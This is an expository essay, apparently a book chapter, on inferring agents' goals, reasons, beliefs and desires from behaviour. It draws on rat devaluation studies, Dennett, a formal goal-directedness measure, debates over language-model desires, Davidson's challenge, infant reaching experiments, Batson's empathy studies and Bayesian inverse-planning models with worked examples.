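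People do have habits, but repetition alone doesn't show that someone is acting from habit. A woman who has taken the same train for ten years may still be taking it to get to work. Whether she takes it on a public holiday, when she doesn't have to work, would be better evidence than the ten years.

### Wanting something one would no longer like

An animal that presses as before in the third stage may not be acting out of habit. It may still be pressing for the food because it hasn't yet discovered that it would dislike the taste. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill once. Only the rats that tasted the solution again before the test pressed less.

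Butterfill thinks the rats that kept pressing were acting purposively, because they still wanted the sugar, and that they stopped once it arrived and they found it disgusting. Their pressing alone can't establish this, because a habit would have looked the same until the sugar came. The rats that tasted the sugar again before the test are better evidence. They had the same training, and the taste gave them no new experience of pressing. If it nevertheless made them press less, both groups had probably been pressing for the sugar.

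However, Rescorla's rats cut back without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action comes to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, with the order reversed for half the rats. In the session with sugar, the rats performed each action about six times a minute. Straight after the session, half of them received the injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar.

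In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after training. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues concluded that actions just before the reward respond directly to its associations, while earlier actions depend on the value the animal has learned from tasting it.

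A change in the last step before a reward is weaker evidence of a goal than a change in an earlier step. If someone falls ill after eating at a restaurant and later turns back at its door, the smell may have been enough to put him off. If he stops booking tables there, that is stronger evidence that he used to book them in order to eat the food.

### When talk of goals earns its place

Outcome devaluation works on animals that eat, but the question of whether behaviour is goal-directed also arises for machines. Even the thermostat passes Dennett's predictive test. A stricter version would require that attributing goals to a machine predict its behaviour in new circumstances better, or more simply, than a mechanical description does.

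The thermostat fails this version of the test. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, or that it switches the heating on when its sensor reads below 20. The second description is just as short and predicts its behaviour better in unusual circumstances. If someone holds a candle near the sensor, for example, the heating will stay off while the room freezes. We could still attribute the desire by adding that the thermostat believes the room is warm, but we would attribute that belief only because we know how the sensor works.

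Dennett's chess computer passes this test, at least for anyone who can't calculate its moves from its wiring. An engineer with enough time might be able to calculate them without mentioning goals. Dennett would say that she, like his Martians, had still missed a pattern, namely that the machine would have found another way to save its rook if the first had been blocked.

The devaluation test makes the same comparison in a laboratory. "The animal presses when it sees the lever" and "the animal presses to get food" predict the same behaviour throughout training. Their predictions differ only after the food has lost its value.

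### A formal measure

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify Dennett's idea. They measure how much better we can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to its left or right. The proposed goal takes the form of a utility function U, which gives 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. It would be too strict to count only perfect cheese-seekers as having this goal, so MacDermott and colleagues consider agents of every level of competence. For each level they use the most random pattern of behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the agent. With a single choice, such an agent picks option d in situation s with probability

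p(d | s) = exp(β × U(d, s)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U(d′, s)) over all the options d′

where U(d, s) is the utility it can expect from that option. The number β represents competence. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β rises it becomes more and more likely to choose the best option.

The measure, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is then

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log p(d | s) − log(1/n)]

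where n is the number of options and the average is over what the agent actually does. The first logarithm is higher when the goal makes the agent's choices more predictable, and the second gives the score for a random guess. For a series of decisions, one adds up the differences, and p also takes later steps into account.

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best value of β is log 2, which gives cheese-seeking a probability of 0.8. The average of log p is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 using natural logarithms. A random guess scores log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that ignored it would score zero.

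Multiplying every utility by two or adding ten to each doesn't change the score, nor should it, because the zero and the unit of utility are conventions. More surprisingly, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failure this consistent is unlikely to be an accident, though they mention that one could give the mouse a negative score.

They also tried the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid towards a goal beside a cliff. Its score fell as they made its moves more random. The score for the stated goal also fell as they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still behaved optimally. Reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Similarly, Dennett's lectern scores zero for wanting to stay where it is, because staying is its only option and log 1 is zero.

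But the measure compares a goal only with random choice, and the more serious alternative is usually that a mechanism produces the behaviour without a goal. A thermostat that always switches on and off correctly could get the highest possible score for keeping a room warm. A rat acting out of habit could score as well as a rat that wants the food, as long as nobody devalues the food. This is possible because the score reflects behaviour only in the circumstances where the agent has been acting, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that changing those circumstances might separate true goals from ones that merely happened to fit the behaviour, but leave this to future work.

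The result also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If we allow any goal about the agent's own movements, everything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because we can always say it wanted to make exactly those movements. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

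### Language models

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word in a text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT builds its replies by repeatedly choosing among the likely words. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether such systems have beliefs, desires and intentions. They argue that a desire requires both inner representations of the world and robust dispositions to act, and they are much more confident that these systems have the representations than the dispositions.

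One example is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program to read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. There are far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all, so this is good evidence that it kept track of the board. It isn't evidence that the model wanted to win, and its training rewarded it only for predicting moves.

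Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question about a language model's desires is whether its outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find that language models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of plans that beliefs and desires produce. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue directly from the fact that these systems answer questions and make suggestions. Sceptics say that the models only repeat patterns from their training text, or rely on memory and shallow short cuts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject these as arguments against representation, but conclude that the evidence about dispositions to act is inconclusive.

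Good play in a familiar game doesn't seem enough to show that a model wants to win, because the model could produce the usual winning move by imitating people who wanted to win, much as a rat can act from habit. An experimenter could change the payoffs so that the usual move loses, and describe the game in several different ways. If the model switched to the new winning move under every description, a goal would explain its choices better than imitation would. If its choices changed with the wording while the payoffs stayed the same, there would be less reason to think it wants to win.

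## Finding which of several possible goals the agent acted on

In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Al has two reasons to mow his lawn one morning. He wants to mow it this week, and this morning suits his schedule. He also wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by starting her mower at dawn, and he thinks that mowing now would do it. Mele stipulates that Al mows for only one of these reasons. Suppose an observer knows that Al has both reasons and isn't acting out of habit. Either reason could explain the mowing, so the observer still doesn't know which one Al acted on.

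### Davidson's challenge

In 1963 Davidson used the fact that people can have reasons they don't act on to argue that reasons are causes, and most philosophers of action came to agree with him. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, reconstructs the argument as an inference to the best explanation. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.
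2. So a desire and a belief that make an action sensible don't yet explain it. We also need to know what "because" means in "Al mowed because he wanted revenge".
3. If the reason he acted on is the one that caused the mowing, we have an answer. The word means much what it does in "the sugar dissolved because it was soluble".
4. No other account of the difference is as good.
5. So the reasons people act on are causes of what they do.

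The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find another way to distinguish the reason Al acted on from the one he had but didn't act on, which is why philosophers call the argument Davidson's challenge.

As the Oedipus example showed, a desire can cause an action without being the desire the agent acted on. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes another of Davidson's examples, in which a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would achieve this, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't let go on purpose.

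The argument also doesn't much help somebody watching Al. Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, objects that we learn from it that the right reason has a corresponding cause, but not which reason that is. Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, separates the question of how we can tell which reason someone acted on from the question of what makes it the reason they acted on, which the challenge conflates.

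Queloz finds an answer to the first question in Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that we go by the surrounding circumstances. In a lecture, Wittgenstein imagined walking along a river with a student called Taylor, who stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor says that he was pointing at something, but perhaps he unconsciously hated Wittgenstein. We would believe Taylor if a church steeple was in view, he had never shown unfriendly feelings, and we knew him to be truthful.

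An agent's own account of why they acted is normally strong evidence, but people sometimes lie about their reasons or deceive themselves. Al, for example, has an obvious motive for saying that the morning was convenient.

### Sehon's reply

Sehon proposes a question that an observer can ask without relying on Al's word. As Stoutland summarizes it, we can find out which of two goals someone acted to achieve by asking whether she would still have acted if the action had achieved the first but been detrimental to the second.

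Suppose that the neighbour had been begging Al to cut his grass before her guests arrived, so that mowing this morning would have delighted her. If he would have mowed anyway, that is evidence he did it because it was convenient. Now suppose that mowing would have annoyed her but also made him late for work. If he would have mowed even then, revenge begins to look like the better explanation.

The question needs careful wording, because if the action would harm one of the goals, the agent may have a new reason not to act. Al might have mowed only for convenience but still refuse to mow if it would please a neighbour he can't stand. It is often better to suppose that the action has no effect on the second goal, for example because the neighbour is away for the week.

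A reviewer of one of Sehon's later books raises another difficulty by imagining a man called Joe, who turns up his radio and might be doing it either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Joe would have turned it up even if his wife had been out shopping. Although this suggests that he was trying to scare the cat, he could still have been trying to annoy his wife, because his desire to scare the cat might have moved him to act only if she had been out.

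So one answer is more informative than the other. If Al never mows when his neighbour is away, revenge made a difference. If he mows regardless, convenience would have been enough to get him to mow, but it may not have been his reason that morning.

Löhrer, who defends Sehon, also says the observer should look for the most valuable goal that the action could serve, given what she knows of the agent's outlook and circumstances. This seems risky as a tie-breaker. If Al is generally sensible, the observer will conclude that he is acting to keep to his schedule, and she will be wrong on the one morning when he is being petty.

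### Norm and the Martians

In another of Mele's objections, Norm is about to climb a ladder to fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind to learn what he intends, paralyse him, and move his muscles with electrical jolts so that his body climbs the ladder as he had planned. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give him back control.

The climbing serves Norm's goal, and it also seems to pass the counterfactual test. If the hat had been in the shed, Norm would have intended to go to the shed, and the Martians would have moved him there. But Mele thinks that Norm isn't acting while the Martians control his body. If he is right, a person's behaviour can fit their goal across a range of circumstances without being something they do in pursuit of it. Norm's case probably lacks an ordinary causal link between his intention and his movements.

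Sehon answers that Norm is acting. If Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger and kill someone, we would hold him fully responsible, and Sehon takes this as evidence that squeezing the trigger would have been his action. He also compares Norm to Jane, who has a paralysed finger. Doctors put a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger, and another in the finger that moves it as she had planned. Sehon says we would treat what Jane does with this finger like anything else she does.

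In a variation on the case, the Martians take over before Norm has formed any desire or intention to climb. Here Sehon is willing to say that Norm isn't acting, because Norm would be baffled to find himself going up a ladder, and the supposed goal wouldn't explain his bafflement. The reviewer replies that people are sometimes surprised by what they are doing on purpose. He was once amazed to find himself standing in the kitchen, though someone who knew how much he liked freshly baked cookies would not have been.

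Jane's case is persuasive but not quite like Norm's. Her devices have no plans, whereas the Martians are agents who decide each time to go along with what Norm intends. It is at least natural to say that they carried him up the ladder. Someone who thinks Norm wouldn't be to blame for the shooting, because the Martians squeezed the trigger, will not accept Sehon's argument from responsibility.

### Whether the counterfactuals replace causes

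Sehon thinks the counterfactuals are true because of what the agent was aiming at. He doesn't claim that having a goal consists in their being true. He thinks facts about what people aim at are basic, with no causal facts underlying them. A causalist thinks the counterfactuals are true because of what caused the action. Löhrer calls this a stalemate, since each side can point to a kind of fact that would make its explanations true.

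In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru concedes that opponents of the causal view have met Davidson's challenge, but he poses another. His example is Amelie, who has two reasons to go to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, and goes only to meet Carol. People like Amelie very often do what they have reason to do. This is to be expected if reasons cause actions, but Capraru says it looks like a staggering coincidence if they don't.

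He adds that on several leading theories of causation, the counterfactuals already imply a causal connection. On one of them, A causes B if intervening to change A, while leaving everything else alone, would change B. Amelie would stay at home if we removed her reason to see Carol and left her reason to see Steve, so her reason to see Carol is a cause of the trip.

George Wilson, who shares much of Sehon's view, has said it is simply a fundamental fact about agency that people don't try to do things without some objective in view. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why their bodies so reliably do what would serve their objectives. Capraru's argument therefore gives the causal view some advantage, but causalists still need to explain what the right kind of causing is, as the climber's case shows.

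The counterfactuals are best treated as evidence, because Joe's case shows that the obvious counterfactual can point to the wrong reason, and Norm's suggests that behaviour can pass the test without being an action. But both sides need this evidence. As Löhrer observes, a causalist can't read Al's mind or watch the chain of events that runs from his brain to the mower, so she has to follow the same procedure as Sehon, even if she regards it only as a way of finding the cause.

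### Comparing the chosen act with the rejected one

An observer needs a list of possible goals before asking what an agent would have done. In *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965), the social psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis described a way to make one. The observer compares what a person chose with what she turned down, and looks for "noncommon effects", which one option has and the other lacks.

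Suppose Amelie chose a weekend in Chicago over one in Boston. Both cities have good museums and the trips cost about the same, so neither the museums nor the price can explain her choice. Carol and Steve live in Chicago, and she knows nobody in Boston. Seeing Carol and seeing Steve are therefore the noncommon effects, and they go on the list. The observer should also list any drawbacks of Boston that Chicago lacks, because Amelie may have been avoiding them, and leave out any effects she didn't foresee.

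The list of possible goals depends on which alternative the agent's choice is compared with. Museums may well explain why she went to Chicago rather than staying at home, but not why she chose it over Boston.

Jones and Davis held that an observer can be more confident when there are few noncommon effects, and that an effect nearly everybody wants reveals little about the person who chose it. If a man takes the better paid of two otherwise similar jobs, we learn hardly anything about him in particular. This second rule is about what makes someone distinctive, and the money may still have been his goal, so an observer trying to identify that goal shouldn't rule it out.

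Amelie's choice rules out all but two goals, and watching her make the same trip again won't show which of the two she acted on. The observer needs a situation in which the two goals would lead her to act differently. If Carol moves to Boston and Steve stays where he is, the observer will learn much more from Amelie's next trip than from her last ten.

### Two toys that change places

Amanda Woodward used this kind of change in an experiment reported in *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach* (1998). Nine-month-olds watched a hand reach onto a small stage where a ball and a teddy bear sat side by side. The hand always went to the same place and grasped the same toy. Woodward repeated this until the infants were looking much less than at the start.

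Up to this point, "going to the left" and "going for the bear" had both described every reach. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some of the trials that followed, the hand went to the new side and grasped the old toy, and in others it went to the old side and grasped the new toy. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy, even though they had already seen that movement many times. They seem to have paid more attention to which toy the hand was reaching for than to where it was going.

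To test whether the infants had merely learned to associate the toy with whatever touched it, Woodward showed other infants a rod, about the size of the actor's arm, which touched the toys in the same way. These infants didn't look longer when the rod touched the new toy. Five-month-olds responded to the hand in a similar but weaker way. Six-month-olds responded much as the nine-month-olds had, but not when a mechanical claw did the grasping. The control conditions count against a simple association, but familiarity may be part of the explanation, since infants have seen far more hands than claws.

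A later experiment by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon (2005) fits well with the idea of noncommon effects. Five-month-olds watched a box that moved by itself towards an object. If a second object had been there all along, the infants looked longer when the box later approached that second object. If the second object appeared only after the early trials, they showed no such difference. A box that approaches the only object on the stage hasn't chosen it over anything else, so its movement is no evidence that it prefers that object to another.

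Woodward's experiment, like the barrier experiment, measured infants' reactions to completed actions, so the failure to replicate findings on infants' anticipatory looks doesn't count directly against it. The experiment doesn't show that infants attribute desires, but an adult could use the same design to find out whether a colleague always takes the same chair because of the chair itself or because of the window beside it.

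### Why people help someone they feel for

Private goals, such as wanting to feel better, are harder to vary. Daniel Batson and colleagues tried to do so in *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981). People who feel sympathy for someone in trouble are more likely to help. They may want the suffering to stop for that person's sake, or they may find it upsetting to watch and want to end their own distress. Helping achieves both goals, while walking away achieves only the second.

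In the first experiment, 44 female students each watched another young woman, Elaine, doing a memory task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was an actress on videotape, but the students believed they were watching her live. She reacted badly to the shocks and explained that as a child she had been thrown from a horse onto an electric fence. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

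Batson and his colleagues varied how easily students could leave if they refused to help. Some had agreed to watch only the first two of up to ten trials, so they could leave at once, while others would have to watch all ten. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that showed values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different. They expected students to feel more empathy for Elaine when she seemed similar to them.

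If students help in order to end their own distress, they should help less when they can easily leave, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes them want Elaine to suffer less, high-empathy students should help just as much when they can easily leave, because leaving does nothing for Elaine. Low-empathy students helping less when leaving is easy would fit both hypotheses, so the crucial group is the high-empathy students who can easily leave.

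People who resemble us may appeal to us in other ways, so a second experiment, with 48 women, varied empathy differently. All of the women took a placebo. Batson and his colleagues told some of them that it would produce feelings of warmth and sensitivity, so that they would attribute any such feelings to the pill and interpret the rest of their response to Elaine as distress. They told the others that the pill would make them uneasy, which left these women to interpret their response to Elaine as empathy.

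The table gives the share who agreed to take Elaine's place.

| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| First experiment, high empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Second experiment, low empathy | 33% | 75% |
| Second experiment, high empathy | 83% | 58% |

When empathy was low, far more students helped if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but when it was high, most helped even if they could leave. In the second experiment, high-empathy women helped less when leaving was hard, but with 12 women in each group the difference was only three people, and it was in the opposite direction to what the distress hypothesis predicts.

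The results are strong evidence against the simplest selfish explanation if the students expected leaving to bring relief. But someone moved by Elaine might expect to keep thinking about her after leaving. Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this possibility by leading some participants to believe they would soon forget the person in need. Those who felt a lot of empathy still helped.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) proposed a different selfish goal. Empathy also makes people sad, and they may help because helping cheers them up and leaving would not. In their experiments, people who felt empathy were less helpful if they had just received money or praise. They were also less helpful if they believed a drug was temporarily keeping their mood from changing, so that helping couldn't improve it.

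Batson and colleagues (1989) replied with an experiment in which some participants expected to see a film that would cheer them up whether they helped or not. High empathy still led to more helping. John Dovidio and colleagues (1990) separated the goals more neatly. They encouraged people to empathise with a student about one of her problems, then gave them a chance to help with that problem or a different one. Helping with either should have cheered them up equally, but empathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused it.

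Cialdini and colleagues (1997) later argued that empathy goes along with a feeling of "oneness", in which people see part of themselves in the other person. If so, people who help out of empathy may in a sense be helping themselves. They asked students how willing they would be to help a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, and found that empathy no longer predicted willingness once they took oneness into account. Batson and colleagues replied the same year with experiments in which empathy increased helping and the merging of self and other did not explain the effect.

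Even if Cialdini's finding is right, it isn't clear that it makes the helper's goal selfish. A father who feels at one with his daughter and gives her the last of the food still knows that she will eat it and he won't. To show that he was after something for himself, one would have to name a benefit to him and find that he stopped giving her food when it no longer brought that benefit.

Generally, a critic names another private benefit of helping, and someone designs an experiment in which helping no longer brings that benefit, or in which the helper can get it without helping. This method can't exclude selfish goals that nobody has thought of. But explanations based on several of the most plausible selfish goals have predicted the results poorly. The altruistic explanation predicted most of these results without needing a new goal each time, which counts in its favour.

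### Mixed motives

Mele simplifies his example by stipulating that Al acted on only one of his reasons, but people often act on several. Amelie could have gone to Chicago to see both Carol and Steve. An observer can investigate this by varying each goal separately. In Amelie's case, that means watching what she does on weekends when both friends are in town, when only Carol is, when only Steve is, and when neither is.

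If she goes when only Carol is there and also when only Steve is there, either friend would have been enough reason for the trip. If she goes for Carol but not for Steve, seeing Steve wasn't enough by itself, though it may still have made the trip more attractive. If she goes only when both are there, she needed both reasons. If she goes even when both are away, the observer has left out a goal, perhaps visiting the museums.

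When either goal would have been enough for Amelie to make the trip, the observer still doesn't know whether she acted on one or both. As in Joe's case, asking more questions about whether she would have made the trip won't help. The smaller choices she made along the way are more useful. If she booked a hotel round the corner from Carol's flat, arranged every meal with Carol, and went home without ringing Steve, it is hard to believe that she went partly to see him. Similarly, a man who mows for revenge may begin under his neighbour's bedroom window and watch the curtains to see whether he has woken the neighbour.

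Batson's figures illustrate the same difficulty. In the first experiment, 82 per cent of the students who felt high empathy and would have had to keep watching agreed to help. So did most of the students with low empathy who would have had to keep watching, and nearly all of those with high empathy who could leave. Either empathy or the prospect of watching would therefore probably have been enough for many of the students who had both motives, and we can't tell from their agreeing to help which one moved them. Each student also took part under only one set of conditions, so the experiment can't show what any particular student would have done under the others. Testing that would require offering the same person several such choices, and she would probably have become suspicious by the second or third.

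## Separating what an agent wants from what it believes

A woman leaves her office to buy a coffee, walks past the café on the corner, and goes to another one five streets away. She may prefer the near café but think it is shut. An observer who has ruled out habit and knows that she only wants coffee will still probably conclude that she prefers the far one.

He can't work out her preference first, because unless she thought both cafés were open, passing the near one isn't good evidence that she prefers the far one. He can't work out her belief first either, because if she wouldn't have gone into the near café anyway, passing it doesn't suggest that she thought it was shut. Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, and Frank Ramsey had already described a way to do this with gambles.

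The same action can also be explained by a stronger desire combined with a weaker belief, or the reverse. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) describes a student called Harold who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went in case it was open. Or he may have known it was closed and come to return a book through the night drop box. The circumstances make some of these explanations more likely than others. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, for example, the last explanation becomes a good guess.

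### Inverse planning

A person planning works out what to do from what she wants and believes. An observer can work backwards from what she did to what she probably wanted and believed. Psychologists call this inverse planning, and *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, sets out an early version.

The observer lists the possible pairs of belief and desire and decides how likely each one is before he sees the act. He assumes that the agent acts roughly sensibly, and estimates how likely the act would be under each pair. Then he applies Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

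P(b, d | a) = P(a | b, d) × P(b, d) ÷ the sum of P(a | b′, d′) × P(b′, d′) over all the pairs b′, d′

Here a is the act, b is a possible belief and d is a possible desire. P(b, d) is the prior probability that the agent has this belief and this desire. P(a | b, d) is the probability that an agent who had them would do a. P(b, d | a) is the probability that the agent has them, given that she did a. Dividing by the sum makes the final probabilities add up to one. To find the probability of a desire by itself, the observer adds up P(b, d | a) over every pair that contains it.

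The term P(a | b, d), the probability of an action given the agent's beliefs and desires, encodes the assumption that agents are roughly sensible. It resembles Sehon's principle R, but it assigns a foolish act a low probability instead of classing it as "unreasonable".

### The café case

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the woman prefers the far café. He thinks there is a 0.1 chance that she believes the near one is shut, whichever she prefers. If she prefers the far café or believes the near one is shut, she will go to the far one with probability 0.9. Otherwise she will go there with probability 0.1, perhaps because she is on the phone and misses the door. After she walks past, the calculation looks like this:

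| She prefers | She believes the near café is | Prior | Chance of going to the far café | Prior × chance | Probability after she walks past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far café | Open | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.69 |
| Far café | Shut | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.08 |
| Near café | Open | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| Near café | Shut | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.468, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chance that she prefers the far café is (0.324 + 0.036) ÷ 0.468, or 0.77. The chance that she thought the near café was shut also rises, from 0.1 to 0.19.

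If the observer knows she saw that the near café was open, he can drop the two rows in which she believes it is shut. The chance that she prefers the far café is then 0.324 ÷ (0.324 + 0.054), or 0.86. If he knows instead that she was certain the near café was shut, the chance stays at 0.4, because she would have walked past it whichever café she preferred.

Her belief and her preference were initially independent, but they no longer are. If a colleague mentions that she prefers the near café, the probability that she thought it was shut rises from 0.19 to 0.5. If the colleague instead says she prefers the far one, that probability falls back to 0.1.

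Watching her for longer helps only up to a point. Suppose she walks past every morning for a month and, if she believed on the first day that the near café was shut, she still believes it on the last. The observer can rule out that she prefers the near café and knows it is open, since she would have gone in by now. But the other three rows predict her behaviour equally well, so the chance that she prefers the far café never rises above 0.40 ÷ 0.46, or 0.87. If he knows that she saw the open door each time, the chance reaches 0.98 after two mornings.

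These results depend heavily on the priors. If the chance that she believes the near café is shut is 0.5, as it might be on a public holiday, the same walk raises the chance that she prefers the far one from 0.4 to only 0.55.

### The food trucks

Ordinary observers may reach much the same judgments as calculations like these would give, even though they don't do the sums. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested this with short animations. A hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

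People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the animation. They also judged that he had expected to find it behind the building.

Sixteen people from a pool of volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology watched 78 of these scenarios, which varied the buildings, the trucks and the student's path. They rated how much he liked each truck and what he had originally thought was in the hidden spot. Baker and colleagues compared their ratings with the output of a model that adds eyesight to inverse planning. For a single step it uses

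Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". S is the situation, including where the trucks are, and P is what the student sees. B₀ is his belief before he looks and B₁ his belief afterwards, while B stands for the two together. D is his desires, in the form of a utility for eating at each truck, and A is what he does. From right to left, the terms on the right give the observer's prior, what the student would see in that situation, how he would revise his belief, and how likely he would then be to take that step. Each step costs him a little, and he chooses by the same exponential rule that MacDermott and colleagues used, so he usually takes the best option but sometimes doesn't.

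They also tested three simpler models. TrueBelief assumes that the student knows where every truck is. NoCost assumes that he doesn't mind how far he walks. MotionHeuristic doesn't model his mind and converts his movements towards and away from each spot directly into ratings. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings across 73 scenarios, where 1 would be a perfect match.

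| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model did best on desires by a clear margin. On beliefs, MotionHeuristic did almost as well, which weakens the case that people must be reasoning about the student's mind. Baker and colleagues reply that MotionHeuristic's predictions fall into two clusters and miss the finer differences in people's ratings. It also needed ten weights fitted to those ratings. The full model's 0.91 for desires somewhat overstates its accuracy, because within each of the seven types of scenario, its predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings.

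The 2011 paper reported very similar figures, 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, but its volunteers and scenarios match those of the later paper, so it is probably an earlier analysis of the same experiment and not a replication. It also includes another alternative model, NoObs, in which the student never revises his beliefs when he sees something new. The figures for NoObs were lower, at 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs.

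A second experiment in the 2017 paper, with 176 people, is more convincing. This time the participants knew what the agent wanted and had to work out what he had seen. He preferred an Afghan food cart to a Burmese one, and either of those to a Colombian one. The Colombian cart was always open but the other two might be closed, and the participants couldn't see where the carts were. In one scenario he looked at the north spot, went far enough to see the west spot, and returned to the north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west. This makes sense if the Afghan cart was closed. He would have eaten there if it had been open, and if he hadn't found it yet he would have gone on to look in the east. The full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.91, and MotionHeuristic's was 0.61.

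People's judgments about beliefs varied more than their judgments about desires, and the model predicted the belief judgments less well. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest that this is because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, a woman's reach for a glass shows what she wants, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass.

In five of the 78 scenarios, no combination of belief and desire made sense of the student's path, because he took a longer route when a shorter one would have served him equally well. The 2017 analysis excluded these scenarios. In the 2011 analysis, they accounted for most of the model's largest errors, which suggests that an observer may misjudge an agent who isn't acting sensibly.

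### Agents whose beliefs are known

A model can match human judgments and still be wrong. A triangle on a screen has no real desires, so nobody could check whether the volunteers had judged them correctly. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) used simulated walkers whose beliefs and desires the researchers had set themselves. Each walker had stable preferences among 24 places and, as in the café case, might wrongly believe that a few of them were closed. The researchers trained a neural network on examples labelled with the right answers, then gave it new walks without labels. The network inferred false beliefs mainly from differences between a walker's usual destinations and its recent ones, since a walker that stops visiting a favourite place may think it has closed.

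Doering and colleagues' network recovered walkers' preferences fairly well but was poor at finding their false beliefs. It was right about 76 per cent of a walker's beliefs, but most of these were that an open place was open. It scored 33 per cent on the places that walkers wrongly thought were closed, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A version with no information about beliefs predicted the walkers' destinations about as well as the full version, while a version without desires did much worse. An observer could therefore be quite good at predicting where somebody will go and still be wrong about what she believes. Doering and colleagues don't claim that behaviour alone would have been enough to identify either attitude, since their network learned from labelled examples. Proofs also show that many different sets of goals can fit the same behaviour.

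Desire and belief are not always the only unknowns. In Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, two people at a food truck might share a burrito by taking bites from the same end. They might badly want the burrito, or there might be no knife nearby, or they might be close enough not to mind. The researchers add a social cost to the physical effort of an action:

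cost = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, I is their intimacy, from 0 to 1, and γ controls how the discomfort shrinks as intimacy grows.

In six experiments with 1,554 people, participants judged much as this model predicts. They took sharing food as stronger evidence of wanting it when the two people had a formal relationship, and declining to share as stronger evidence of not wanting it when the two were a couple. A version of the model without the social cost predicted almost none of these differences. The full model's correlations with people's judgments were about 0.99. These are for averages over many scenarios, which smooth out much of the noise, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.91 for individual food-truck scenarios.

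Chen and colleagues also point out that in earlier tests, the experimenter decided in advance what the agent could have done instead. In ordinary life, an observer has to work that out. Sharing one burrito reveals little about two people's friendship if the truck had only one left. The researchers used a language model to list plausible alternatives and score them. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that also chooses which mental states to include, adjusting its model as it goes. Both approaches save the observer work, but they can't recover the real alternative or the real belief if the list omits it.

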